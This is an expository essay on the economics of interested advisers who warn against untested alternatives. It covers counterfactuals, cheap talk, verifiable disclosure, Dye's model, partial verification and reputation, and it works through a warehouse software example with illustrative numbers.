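# Strategic claims about the risks of untested alternatives

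## Three kinds of claim and when each can be checked

People choosing between a familiar option and a new one often ask someone who knows more than they do. Sometimes that adviser gains if they stay with the familiar option, and warns them that the new one is dangerous. The warning may be honest and correct, or it may only protect the adviser's business. Economists and statisticians have studied when a listener can tell the difference, which depends heavily on what the listener can later observe.

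Suppose a company has run its warehouses on one supplier's software for ten years, and a rival offers a new system that no customer has installed yet. The managers ask their current supplier for an opinion, and the supplier says the rival's system will fail under a full load. The managers renew the old contract, and years later nobody knows whether the supplier was right.

The computer industry uses "FUD" for the sales technique of instilling "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" in customers who are considering a competitor's machines. Lysator's *FUD*, a copy of an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, credits the term to Gene Amdahl, who left IBM to found a competing company and said IBM's sales staff used the technique on his potential customers. Amdahl was a competitor with a grievance, and his definition does not establish that the sales staff were wrong about any particular machine.

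The *adviser* knows more about the options than the *chooser* and makes claims about them. The chooser hears the claims and picks an option. A *tested option* is in use, so people can observe its results. An *untested alternative* is an option nobody has tried, so it has no results yet. In the warehouse case, the supplier is the adviser, the managers are the chooser, and the rival's system is the untested alternative.

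### Record, forecast and counterfactual

A supplier in this position will usually mix claims that differ in when, if ever, the client can check them. "Our system stopped for four hours last year" is about the tested option's record, and the managers can check it in their own logs right away. "It will run as well next year" is a forecast about the option they are about to choose, so they have to wait to find out whether it is true. "If you had bought the rival's system, your warehouses would have stood still" is a *counterfactual claim*, a claim about what would have happened under an option that was not chosen. The managers can't check it even by waiting, because the event it describes never takes place.

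The warning that the rival's system will fail can belong to either of the last two groups, depending on what the managers do. If they install the system, the warning is a forecast, and they will soon know whether it was right. If they follow the advice, the warning becomes a claim about what would have happened, so they lose the chance to test it.

All three kinds of claim appeared in a dispute over launching American military satellites. United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, held the business, and SpaceX wanted a share of it. According to a University of Illinois account of a 2014 Senate hearing, ULA's rockets had a nearly perfect record since 2002, which anyone could check against the launch logs. ULA made the forecast a year later, in a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2015). It warned that unless Congress changed a provision of the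 defence budget law, SpaceX would have a monopoly on an important class of launches without being able to do everything ULA's Atlas V rocket could do. (ULA did not say that SpaceX's rockets would fail.) If Congress made the change, nobody would see whether the monopoly would have arisen without it.

The counterfactual claim came from the challenger, SpaceX. SatNews' *SpaceX's Elon Musk Before The U.S. Senate On Defense Appropriations* (2014) quotes an argument about what would have followed "had SpaceX been awarded the missions" that ULA received in a large order without competition. Challengers can make such claims as well as established suppliers, because anyone whose proposal lost can say that it would have done better.

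### Why nobody observes the option not taken

The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its usual name, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". He considers a unit *u*, which may be a person, a plot of land or a machine, and two treatments, *t* and *c*, either of which the unit could receive. Each treatment has its own potential response: *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) is the result that would follow if *u* received *t*, and *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*) the result that would follow if *u* received *c*. The effect of *t* on this unit, relative to *c*, is the difference

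*Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) − *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*).

A unit can receive only one of the two treatments at a time, so an observer sees one of the two terms and never the difference between them. In the warehouse case, *u* is the company over the coming year, *t* is the rival's system, *c* is the present one, and *Y* might be the hours of work lost to breakdowns. Once the managers have renewed the contract, they will learn *Y*<sub>c</sub>(*u*) exactly, but they will not observe *Y*<sub>t</sub>(*u*), which the supplier's warning was about.

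Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who will live another four years with the standard treatment but would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery. Suppose that her doctor advises against the surgery. The advice is right and gives Joyce three more years, yet nothing that happens to her will ever confirm it. Now suppose that the surgery would have given her twenty years. The same advice would have been badly wrong, but Joyce would still have lived the same four years. The outcome therefore cannot separate good warnings from bad ones, though the lack of a check is no reason to think that a warning is false.

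People who defend their own decisions also benefit when no one can see how the alternative would have turned out. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, notes that after a decision with poor results, one can always argue that the alternative would have been worse. His main example is a government and its opposition, where the public experiences the results of the government's actions but never sees what the opposition's proposals would have produced.

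Holland stressed the word "observe". He thought we could still learn about the missing term, and he described two ways to do so, each resting on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One, which he called the scientific solution, is to assume that different units, or the same unit at different times, respond alike. Someone who flicks a light switch can justifiably believe they know what the room would be like with the switch in either position, as long as the light has not been flickering by itself. A child who spends a year on a novel arithmetic course is a harder case, because the same child cannot go back and spend that year on the standard course instead.

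The American defence department relied on something like the light-switch assumption with SpaceX. Estevez (2014) told the Senate that the Air Force had bought launches for lower-risk missions from the company, which let a new entrant gain experience before it competed for national security launches. Success on such missions is evidence about harder ones only to the extent that the two are alike. An adviser who wants to maintain a warning after a successful trial can reply that the real job is different, and will sometimes be right.

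Holland's statistical solution estimates an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single unit. If some units receive *t* and others receive *c*, the difference between the group averages can estimate the average effect, provided that the groups are comparable. Random assignment makes comparability plausible. Without it, the average result among those who received *t* may differ from the average that everyone would have had under *t*. For example, the first companies to install a new system may be the ones with the simplest warehouses. Even a good estimate of the average can describe a particular company badly if effects vary a great deal between companies. If an alternative is untested everywhere, no group has received *t*, so there is no difference between groups to measure.

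Even when everyone has seen an option work, they may not know whether an alternative would have done as well. Economists call goods and services *credence goods* when an expert knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the owner cannot tell that the cheaper job would have been enough. In an example from *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a mechanic changes brake shoes too early, and the owner cannot tell because the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also point out that a customer may not even be able to tell whether the garage did the work it charged for.

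Figures for whole populations can still provide some evidence of unnecessary operations, though they cannot identify which patients had them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were. The groups were not randomly assigned, and physicians may be healthier than other people or more reluctant to have surgery, so the gap only suggests that some operations were unnecessary.

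### Cheap talk, hard evidence and the ground between

When observation cannot settle a claim, the chooser has to ask what else backs it. Often nothing does, and game theorists call such a claim *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987) defines in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". An example is a supplier's remark over lunch that the rival's system will never cope.

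*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that words which do not directly change anybody's payoff can still affect payoffs, because people act on them. In its example, a worker, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with two jobs to fill does not. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and miserable in the demanding job when it is low, she has no reason to lie. She states her ability, the employer believes her, and both are better off. If instead the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. A supplier who earns the same from a renewed contract whether or not the rival's system works is much like Sally in this second case.

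*Hard evidence* is material that an adviser can show or withhold but cannot fake. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a company selling its shares that presents an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by its bankers and a demonstration of its new technology. The audited accounts come close to hard evidence about the past. The bankers' review lends the forecast some credibility, but the forecast can't be checked against actual earnings until next year. Most sales presentations contain such a mixture, and a listener who has just seen solid figures about the past can easily trust the projections just as much.

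Information is *partially verifiable* when some claims, or some parts of a claim, can be checked and others cannot. In an early formal treatment, *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986), the messages a person can send depend on the truth about that person. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) uses the same device to place the cases on one scale. Let *s* be what the adviser has found out and *M*(*s*) the set of things an adviser who has found out *s* can say.

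- With cheap talk, *M*(*s*) is the same set for every *s*. The adviser can say anything, whatever the findings were.
- With full verifiability, for every *s* there is a message that only an adviser who found *s* can send, so each finding can be proved.
- With partial verifiability, everything in *M*(*s*) is also in *M*(*s*′) for some other finding *s*′. An adviser who found *s*′ can then always pass for one who found *s*.

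In one of Escudé's examples, only advisers whose findings meet a threshold can prove it with a certificate. But they can also withhold the certificate and claim to know nothing, and the listener cannot tell this from real ignorance. *Verification Required* (2026), a paper on persuasion by AI systems, finds the same mixture of provable and unprovable statements in recruitment screening and claims processing, where software can check some attributes but others are subjective or costly to confirm.

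The warehouse supplier's position can be only partly checked, because there are ten years of logs on the present system but only the supplier's word about the rival's.

Escudé lists checks by the listener or a third party, disclosure rules, contracts and reputation as things that could limit what an adviser can say. *Reputation* is what people believe about an adviser because of how earlier claims turned out. It restrains an adviser who expects to need their trust again and expects false claims to be discovered.

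### An example with numbers

The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers. They come from no study, and they stay the same wherever the example returns.

A person is choosing between a tested option and an untested alternative. The tested option is the baseline, so its value is 0. The alternative is worth +1 if it is sound and −1 if it is unsound. The person thinks the probability that it is sound is 0.6.

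We assume the adviser knows whether the alternative is sound. A real supplier may know little about a rival's product, but this assumption separates honesty from competence. The adviser gains *G* = 2 if the chooser keeps the tested option, whether or not the alternative is sound. An adviser gives a *false warning* by saying the alternative is unsound while knowing that it is sound. If somebody exposes a false warning, the adviser loses *L* = 10.

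| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tested option, to the chooser | 0 |
| Alternative if sound, to the chooser | +1 |
| Alternative if unsound, to the chooser | −1 |
| Probability that the alternative is sound | 0.6 |
| Adviser's gain if the chooser keeps the tested option (*G*) | 2 |
| Adviser's loss if somebody exposes a false warning (*L*) | 10 |

Without any advice, the chooser compares 0 with the expected value of the alternative:

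0.6 × (+1) + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

Since 0.2 is more than 0, the chooser tries the alternative, and the adviser does not collect *G*. To change that decision, the adviser would have to say something that lowers the chooser's probability of soundness below one half, where the two options are worth the same.

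## What an adviser can convey when only one option has evidence

Suppose the adviser in the numerical example can use only words to get the tested option kept. The adviser has no test results to show, and nobody will ever expose a false warning, so *L* is 0 instead of 10.

### Why a bare warning changes nothing

If the chooser believes whatever the adviser says, the adviser can collect 2 by warning against the alternative, because the chooser then keeps the tested option. Lying carries no penalty, so the adviser gives this warning whether or not the alternative is sound. As a result, 60 per cent of the warnings are about sound alternatives, and a chooser who hears one should still think the probability of soundness is 0.6. Trying the alternative is still worth 0.2 on average, so the chooser should ignore the warning and try it.

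Better wording doesn't help. Among all the things the adviser could say, some statement gives the highest chance that the chooser keeps the tested option, and the adviser will choose that statement whatever the truth is. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, give the general form of this result. If the chooser has only two actions and the adviser strictly prefers the same one in every case, then in equilibrium every message leads to the same action, or to the same odds between the two. (In an *equilibrium*, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.)

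This leaves the chooser worse off. A chooser who knew whether the alternative was sound would try it if it was and keep the tested option if it was not, which is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Without usable advice, the chooser gets 0.2. The 0.4 difference comes from the cases in which the alternative is unsound and the adviser correctly says so, but the chooser tries it anyway.

Real customers do act on warnings from interested suppliers, and they are not always foolish to do so. The argument above assumes that the chooser knows what the adviser wants. Suppose instead the chooser thinks there is a probability *h* that the adviser always tells the truth, and that otherwise the adviser always warns. The probability that the alternative is sound, after a warning, is then

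0.6(1 − *h*) / [0.6(1 − *h*) + 0.4],

which is below one half when *h* is more than one third. A chooser who gives the adviser a 40 per cent chance of being honest should heed the warning, and a dishonest adviser then profits from the chance that they are honest.

### Interests that partly agree

An adviser's words can also convey information when what the adviser wants depends on the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed this in 1982, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh restate their standard example in *Comparative Cheap Talk*. The adviser knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chooser picks a number *a*. The chooser's payoff is −(*a* − θ)², so the chooser wants *a* to equal θ. The adviser's payoff is −(*a* − (θ + *b*))², so the adviser wants *a* to exceed θ by a fixed bias *b*.

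In the warehouse case, θ could be the share of warehouses that the company should leave on the old software. The supplier might want the share left to be ten percentage points higher than θ, so *b* = 0.1. If the managers believed the supplier's figure, the supplier would report θ plus ten points. The managers would learn to subtract ten, the supplier would add more, and soon the managers could learn nothing from the exact figure.

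A vaguer statement can survive. Suppose the supplier says only "keep a few" or "keep most", with a dividing line at *x*. Managers who hear "a few" know that θ lies between 0 and *x* and choose the middle, *x*/2. Managers who hear "most" choose (1 + *x*)/2. For the supplier to have no reason to lie on either side of the line, its preferred share at the line has to be halfway between those two choices:

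*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the line between "a few" and "most" is at 0.3. The managers keep 15 per cent of the warehouses on the old system if the supplier says "a few" and 65 per cent if it says "most". A supplier whose client should keep exactly 30 per cent would like it to keep 40, which is 25 points from either result, so the supplier doesn't mind which statement it makes. Below the line it prefers to say "a few", because 65 per cent would be too many even for the supplier. When *b* reaches one quarter, the line disappears and the managers learn nothing from either statement.

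This works only because the decision comes in degrees and the supplier does not want the managers to keep everything. Neither is true in the numerical example, where the adviser gains 2 from a yes-or-no decision whatever the truth. A real supplier may have some interest in moderation, for instance if it would lose the client when an overloaded old system broke down.

Even when information gets through, it may benefit the adviser rather than the chooser. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study a version of the game with many possible actions and much uncertainty. They find an equilibrium in which the outcome is exactly what the adviser would have picked with full authority over the decision. In Crawford and Sobel's simpler setting, by contrast, the equilibrium outcomes are inefficient and favour the chooser.

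*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that an adviser whose preferences do not depend on the truth can always find a credible comparative statement when the truth has several dimensions, because exaggerating on one dimension means giving something up on another. For example, a shop might sell two products, A and B, whose qualities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A customer who learns only that A is better will raise their estimate of A from 1/2 to 2/3 and lower their estimate of B from 1/2 to 1/3. If the shop earns the same from either product, it gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

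Chakraborty and Harbaugh add that the statement benefits an adviser whose preferences are *quasiconvex*, meaning that the adviser never values an average of two sets of estimates more than the better of the two. The shop has such preferences if the customer will buy at most one product and the chance of a sale depends on the higher estimate. The comparison raises that estimate from 1/2 to 2/3.

The warehouse supplier could similarly say that the rival's system is weaker under load than in security. This might help the managers decide what to ask the rival about, but it won't by itself persuade them to keep the old system. Ball and Gao point out that comparisons stop being persuasive when the chooser has only two actions, because the adviser would make whichever comparison was more likely to lead to the action the adviser prefers.

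Advisers who want a change have a related difficulty. *Pandering to Persuade*, by Che and colleagues, models an adviser and a chooser who rank the new alternatives the same way but disagree about the outside option, which here would be the tested one. If the adviser always named the best alternative, the chooser would find some recommendations attractive enough to give up the outside option and would reject others. This tempts the adviser to recommend whatever the chooser is likely to accept.

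### When silence gives the bad news away

An adviser who holds hard evidence is in a different position, because hiding it may be useless, as Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains the argument with students who can choose whether to reveal their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 reveal them. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. The remaining silent students then average 2.45, so everyone above that has a reason to reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until silence implies an average of 2.0.

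The same reasoning applies to the warehouse supplier's record. The managers know ten years of logs exist, so if the supplier declined to show last year's figures, they would assume the figures were bad.

Unravelling can stop early when the chooser has only two actions. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, assume that every message must include the truth but may also include other possibilities. Suppose the present system's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the managers will renew the contract if they expect a quality of at least 0.6. An auditor confirms the statement "our quality is at least 0.2", which any supplier above 0.2 can make. Those suppliers average 0.6, so the managers renew. Half of them are below 0.6, and the managers would have dropped them if they had seen the exact figure. The better suppliers could prove that they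 are better, but they would gain nothing because they already have the contract.

In the numerical example, the alternative can only be sound or unsound, and proof would solve the chooser's problem. Suppose the adviser can prove it whenever the alternative is unsound. The adviser will then always do so, since that secures the gain of 2. The chooser can therefore infer from a warning without proof that the alternative is sound. The chooser keeps the tested option when there is proof, tries the alternative when there is none, and gets the full 0.6.

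### When the evidence may not exist

This works only if the chooser is sure that the adviser could have produced the evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) models why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In the model, a manager may have no information and can't prove that he has none. Investors then can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

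Let *q* measure how strongly the evidence favours what the adviser wants, and let it be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Evidence exists with probability *e*. Advisers who hold evidence above some threshold *q*<sub>0</sub> show it, and those below it stay silent. The silent group therefore contains

- advisers without evidence, a share 1 − *e* of all advisers, whose average quality is 1/2
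- advisers who hold evidence below the threshold, a share *eq*<sub>0</sub>, whose average quality is *q*<sub>0</sub>/2.

An adviser exactly at the threshold must do equally well by showing the evidence and by hiding it, so *q*<sub>0</sub> has to equal the average of the silent group:

*q*<sub>0</sub> = [(1 − *e*)/2 + *eq*<sub>0</sub>²/2] / [(1 − *e*) + *eq*<sub>0</sub>].

The solution is *q*<sub>0</sub> = √(1 − *e*) / (1 + √(1 − *e*)). When evidence is certain to exist, the threshold is 0 and everyone speaks, as with the grades. When evidence exists with probability 0.9, the threshold is about 0.24, so almost a quarter of the advisers who hold evidence conceal it. The threshold rises to 0.41 when the probability is 0.5 and to 0.49 when it is 0.1. It never reaches the average of 0.5, because the silent group always includes some advisers with bad news.

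With the same change, the adviser in the numerical example still knows whether the alternative is sound but can prove it only with probability *e*. A warning without proof comes from every adviser who knows the alternative is sound and from those who know it is unsound but lack the evidence. After such a warning, the chooser's probability that the alternative is sound is 0.6 / [0.6 + 0.4(1 − *e*)]. The expected value of the whole arrangement to the chooser is 0.2 + 0.4*e*.

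| Probability that evidence exists (*e*) | Dye's threshold (*q*<sub>0</sub>) | Probability that the alternative is sound, after a warning without proof | Expected value to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

An untested alternative belongs near the bottom of the table. No company has installed the rival's system, so nobody expects the supplier to have logs of its failures, and the managers learn almost nothing when the supplier shows none. If fifty warehouses had been running the rival's system, the managers could reasonably ask why a supplier who calls it dangerous has not produced any incident reports.

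This matters most to a chooser who already leans towards the tested option. A chooser more cautious than the one in the example might start with a probability of 0.45 that the alternative is sound. If evidence exists with probability 0.9, a warning without proof raises that figure to 0.89, and this person tries the alternative. If evidence exists with probability 0.1, the same warning raises it only to 0.48, and the person stays with the tested option. In both cases the adviser may know that the alternative is sound.

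Smith covers a second reason for silence, the possible cost of disclosure. If showing the evidence costs *c*, the threshold *q*<sub>0</sub> solves *q*<sub>0</sub> − *c* = *q*<sub>0</sub>/2, so *q*<sub>0</sub> = 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, advisers with evidence below 0.2 keep quiet even though everyone knows they have evidence. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. The cost may come from producing and checking the information, which for an untested option could mean building a pilot installation first.

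Neither model fits all the facts. Smith thinks Dye's account suits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trial results can be verified and arrive at times that outsiders don't know. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since a company almost certainly has some information about its own earnings. Managers also disclose bad news more often than such models can explain. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they delay.

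### Choosing what to find out

So far the adviser has either had evidence or lacked it, but in practice advisers also decide which questions to investigate. Suppose the supplier offers to test the rival's system, and the managers can verify both the result and how the test works. The supplier designs a test that fails every unsound system and two thirds of the sound ones.

With the numbers of the example, the alternative fails with probability 0.4 + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.8. Half of the systems that fail are sound, so a failure leaves the chooser indifferent, and we can assume that the chooser then stays with the tested option. A slightly milder test would make staying strictly better after a failure. The alternative passes with probability 0.2, and is then certainly sound. The chooser's expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, the same as with no advice. The adviser now expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6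 without lying or hiding any results.

Escudé studies advisers who can learn in private and at no cost, and finds that what they can prove determines what they choose to learn. If the adviser can prove news that is better for their case than the chooser's starting belief, the chooser ends up knowing everything the adviser has discovered, so the adviser can keep an advantage only by choosing what not to learn. If the adviser can't prove any such news, there is an equilibrium in which they learn nothing, and no other equilibrium is better for them. A supplier who could never prove a fault in the rival's system therefore has little reason to look for one.

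Escudé also works out which kind of verifiability is best for the chooser. Only conclusive evidence for the adviser's case should be provable. In the example, the severe test would then be worthless to the adviser, because a failure is not conclusive. The adviser would do best to learn the whole truth and prove unsoundness in the 40 per cent of cases where it exists, and the chooser would get 0.6.

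### Using results from nearby options

An adviser can discourage a chooser from trying an untested alternative by citing the results of similar options, if any have been tried. *The Power of Referential Advice* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, 2021) studies *referential advice*, which includes information about options other than the recommended one. It shows that this information can make a recommendation more persuasive by putting the chooser off the other options.

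In their model, the options are arranged in a row, starting with a default whose result is 0 and known to everyone. Each further option's result differs from the previous one's by an average improvement plus a random change, so one option's result is a clue to the results of nearby options. Only the adviser knows all the results. The adviser has hard evidence of each one and wants the chooser to stay as close to the default as possible. The chooser dislikes risk and wants a result as close as possible to a target *b*. In the warehouse case, the default could be the present system, and each further option could replace a little more of it.

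Suppose the target is 1, the default result is 0, and each unit of distance from the default adds 1 to both the expected result and its variance. Staying at the default gives the chooser a payoff of −(1 − 0)² = −1. Without advice, the chooser does best by moving half a unit. The expected result and variance there are both 0.5, so the expected payoff is −(1 − 0.5)² − 0.5 = −0.75. Moving further would bring the expected result closer to the target, but the added risk would outweigh the improvement.

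Suppose the adviser reveals a single option and recommends it. Callander and colleagues find that when there are very many options, even the chooser's worst equilibrium gives a result of about 0.5. Because the result is certain, the chooser's payoff is −0.25, which is better than going without advice. The adviser gains nothing on average from speaking.

The adviser does better by revealing every result from the default outwards and stopping as soon as the chooser no longer wants to go beyond the revealed options. Suppose the options next to the default are worse than it, and one of them gives a result of −0.25. From there, the chooser can expect a payoff of at most −1 from any unrevealed option further along, the same as from the default. The adviser stops there and the chooser keeps the default, even though there may be an excellent option a little further along that the adviser knows about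 and has not mentioned.

In a 2020 presentation of the model, Callander and colleagues conclude that, more often than not, such advice leaves the chooser worse off than having no advice. The chooser still seeks it because it prevents rare disasters. They add that choosers benefit from rules and norms that require advice to be simple.

In the model, the adviser has real results for every option, so the model does not cover an alternative with no results. It does show how an adviser could protect the present system by citing true reports of failed trials with older or smaller systems. The managers would need to ask how the supplier chose those trials and whether anyone has results from systems closer to the one they are considering.

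### Claims that managers can check in part

A supplier's presentation normally covers both options, and Green and Laffont's idea of letting the available messages depend on the truth gives a way to separate its parts. Write *r* for the record of the present system and *a* for the state of the alternative, which is either sound or unsound. The managers have the logs, so the supplier has to report *r* correctly. It can say what it likes about *a*. The set of possible messages is therefore

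*M*(*r*, *a*) = {(*r*, "sound"), (*r*, "unsound")}.

What a supplier can say depends on its record, *r*, but not on the soundness of the alternative, *a*. Two suppliers with the same record can therefore say the same things, even if one faces a sound rival and the other an unsound one. Both will choose the statement that is more likely to save the contract, so the warning about the alternative is cheap talk, however carefully the managers check the claims about the record. If the two systems share a component, the managers may learn something about the alternative from the record, but the supplier's warning still adds nothing.

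Some things can be shown to exist but can't be shown to be absent. Cabau and Li (2023) give the example of accounting errors. They also remark that it is easier to argue from history than from forecasts. Both observations favour the tested option. Its supplier can point to ten years of operation, while the rival has no history and can't prove that its system has no fatal fault. If the supplier finds a fault in the rival's system, it can demonstrate that fault, so a warning that names a specific defect deserves more attention than a general prediction of failure.

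Ball and Gao ask what happens when the chooser can check one part of a claim before deciding. Their product has *N* attributes, each either good or bad, and the seller knows them all. The attributes matter equally to the buyer, who thinks they are all equally likely to be good before hearing from the seller. The seller always wants a sale and can say anything without penalty. After hearing the seller, the buyer checks one attribute, learns for certain whether it is good, and decides whether to buy at a fixed price.

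In some equilibria, the seller names the *k* best attributes without saying how good they are. The buyer picks one of these at random, checks it, and buys only if it is good. Suppose there are three attributes and only the first is good. If *k* = 2, the seller names either the first and second or the first and third, and the buyer has an even chance of checking the good one.

In one of Ball and Gao's examples, a product has four attributes and is worth as much to the buyer as the number of good ones, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If the price is 1.5 and the seller says nothing, the buyer checks one attribute at random, finds it good half the time, and buys when it is. If the seller names the best attribute, the buyer checks that one and finds it good unless all four are bad, so the chance of a sale rises to 0.8. Their formulas imply that the buyer also gains slightly, with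 an expected surplus of 0.80 instead of 0.75. Because the buyer can check, the seller's claim is informative even though the seller could name any attribute and always wants a sale.

Naming only the best attribute stops working when the price is above about 1.67. Finding that the best attribute is good is weak evidence about the rest, so the buyer would rather check one of the others. The seller then has to name two or three attributes to be believed, and above a price of about 2.33 the seller gains nothing from talking.

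Ball and Gao also show how far a single check can limit lying. A seller with three good attributes can copy whatever a seller with four would say, and the buyer detects the lie only by checking the one bad attribute. In any equilibrium, the seller with three therefore makes a sale at least three quarters as often as the seller with four. With no check, the two would have to sell equally often.

The same reasoning applies to warnings. A supplier who wants the managers to reject a rival's system will direct them to the attribute most likely to be bad. If the managers can inspect that attribute, and know that the supplier has picked out the worst one, a good result is strong evidence that the others are good too. Some attributes, however, cannot be inspected before purchase. Managers can read a new system's security certificate, but they cannot inspect how it will perform under a full load in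 their own warehouses, and a shrewd supplier may warn them about that instead.

This result depends on the model's assumptions. If some attributes mattered more than others, the seller would have other ways to steer the check. The model also assumes that checking costs nothing up to the limit and is impossible beyond it. If the adviser had different preferences, the chooser could do much better. Ball and Gao note that Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, give the exact condition on the adviser's preferences under which one check lets the chooser learn the whole truth, though an adviser who simply wants a sale does not meet it. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, compared in the laboratory what happens when the adviser or the chooser decides which part to check.

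### What a demand for proof costs

With some advisers, the managers would be mistaken to disregard every claim that comes without evidence, even if unproven warnings from an interested adviser carry no information. Lizzeri, Lou and Perego (2026), in *The Limits of Verifiability*, compare verifiable with unverifiable communication when the two sides' interests partly agree and the adviser knows more than the evidence can prove. Tying claims to evidence makes the adviser more credible, but it prevents them from explaining what they know when the evidence gives a wrong impression.

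Lizzeri and colleagues find that verifiability helps communication when the adviser's interests differ enough from those of the person being advised, but hinders it when their interests are close enough. When their interests are close, full disclosure of the evidence is inefficient, and the adviser would not keep it up in equilibrium. Institutions that require verification may therefore sometimes reduce what people learn from each other.

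The numerical example covers only the extreme cases, but it gives an idea of the amounts involved. Suppose evidence about the alternative exists with probability 0.1, as it might for an option nobody has tried. A chooser who listens only to proof gets 0.24, whoever the adviser is. If the adviser always wants the tested option kept, this is slightly better than the 0.2 the chooser would get from words alone. If the adviser wants what the chooser wants, words alone would give 0.6, so the chooser loses more than half the value of the advice by demanding proof.

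Lizzeri and colleagues also study the case where both kinds of communication are available, and find that unverifiable statements can put misleading evidence into context. The supplier's logs might show no breakdowns for a year because the warehouses were half empty. An engineer who shares the managers' interests could tell them this, even if no document proves it.

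## How later checking and reputation restrain misreporting

Suppose that if a warning is false, people later discover this with probability *d*, the *detection probability*. In the numerical example, the adviser gains *G* = 2 if a warning works and loses *L* = 10 if people discover that it was false.

An adviser who knows the alternative is sound can say so and get 0, because the chooser will then try it. If the chooser would follow a warning, lying is worth

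*G* − *d* × *L* = 2 − 10*d*.

The adviser therefore gains nothing by lying when *d* × *L* is at least *G*, which here means *d* is at least 0.2. (At exactly 0.2 the adviser is indifferent, and we can assume they tell the truth.) The adviser then warns only against unsound alternatives, so the chooser can follow every warning and get the full 0.6.

If *d* is only 0.1, the chooser can't follow every warning, because the adviser would then always lie. If the chooser ignored every warning, the adviser would have nothing to gain by lying. In equilibrium, the adviser warns against two thirds of the sound alternatives, which makes half of all warnings false and leaves the chooser indifferent between following a warning and ignoring it. The chooser follows half of the warnings, so a lie gains the adviser 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, which equals the expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The chooser gets 0.2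 on average, the same as with no advice. In this example, checking doesn't help the chooser until *d* reaches 0.2.

The loss also has to come soon enough for the adviser to care about it. Suppose the adviser counts a loss next year as 90 per cent of the same loss today. A loss of 10 in five years then counts as 5.9, so *d* has to be at least 0.34. If it comes in ten years, *d* has to be at least 0.57. If it comes in sixteen years, it counts as less than 2, and even certain exposure would not prevent the lie. A salesperson who expects to change employers within two years may ignore the loss.

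These calculations assume that a false warning is equally likely to be discovered whether or not the chooser follows it, which is rarely true of an untested alternative.

### What a lie can cost

Some deterrents to lying are direct. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions fines after a random audit, the work of falsifying figures, and people's dislike of lying, which experimenters have found even when lying carries no penalty. In his model, the deterrent is stronger for bigger lies, and each further exaggeration adds more to it than the last.

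Such a cost changes the earlier case of the supplier who wants ten percentage points more of the warehouses left on the old software than is best for the managers. When words were free, the supplier's exact figure ended up meaning nothing. Now suppose that an exaggeration of size *e* costs the supplier *k* × *e*². If the managers correct for the exaggeration and choose the right share, pushing them slightly higher is still worth 2*b* per unit to the supplier, where *b* = 0.1 is the supplier's bias. A slightly larger exaggeration costs 2*ke* per unit. The two balance when

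*e* = *b*/*k*.

With *k* = 1, the supplier adds ten points and no more, and the managers subtract ten to get the right figure. With *k* = 2, the supplier adds five. The supplier gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because managers who expect an inflated figure would subtract the expected exaggeration from an honest one too.

A client can infer an adviser's true findings from a claim only if the claim is away from the ends of the scale. Nobody can recommend keeping more than 100 per cent of the warehouses, so suppliers whose true figures are high end up making the same claim. Kartik finds this bunching among the highest claims however much an adviser loses by lying, although there is less of it when the loss is greater. A client who hears the strongest possible warning therefore can't tell how bad the adviser's findings were.

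An adviser can also lose a reputation for honesty. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how someone whose motives are uncertain can become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and when they gain more by lying than by protecting that reputation. Accurate advice on small matters is therefore weak evidence of honesty on a large one. The supplier might give good advice for years about printers and spare parts, then lie when the whole contract is at stake. If the contract were worth 12 to the supplier and exposure still meant a loss of 10, the condition *d* × *L* ≥ *G* would fail even if exposure were certain, and the supplier would lie.

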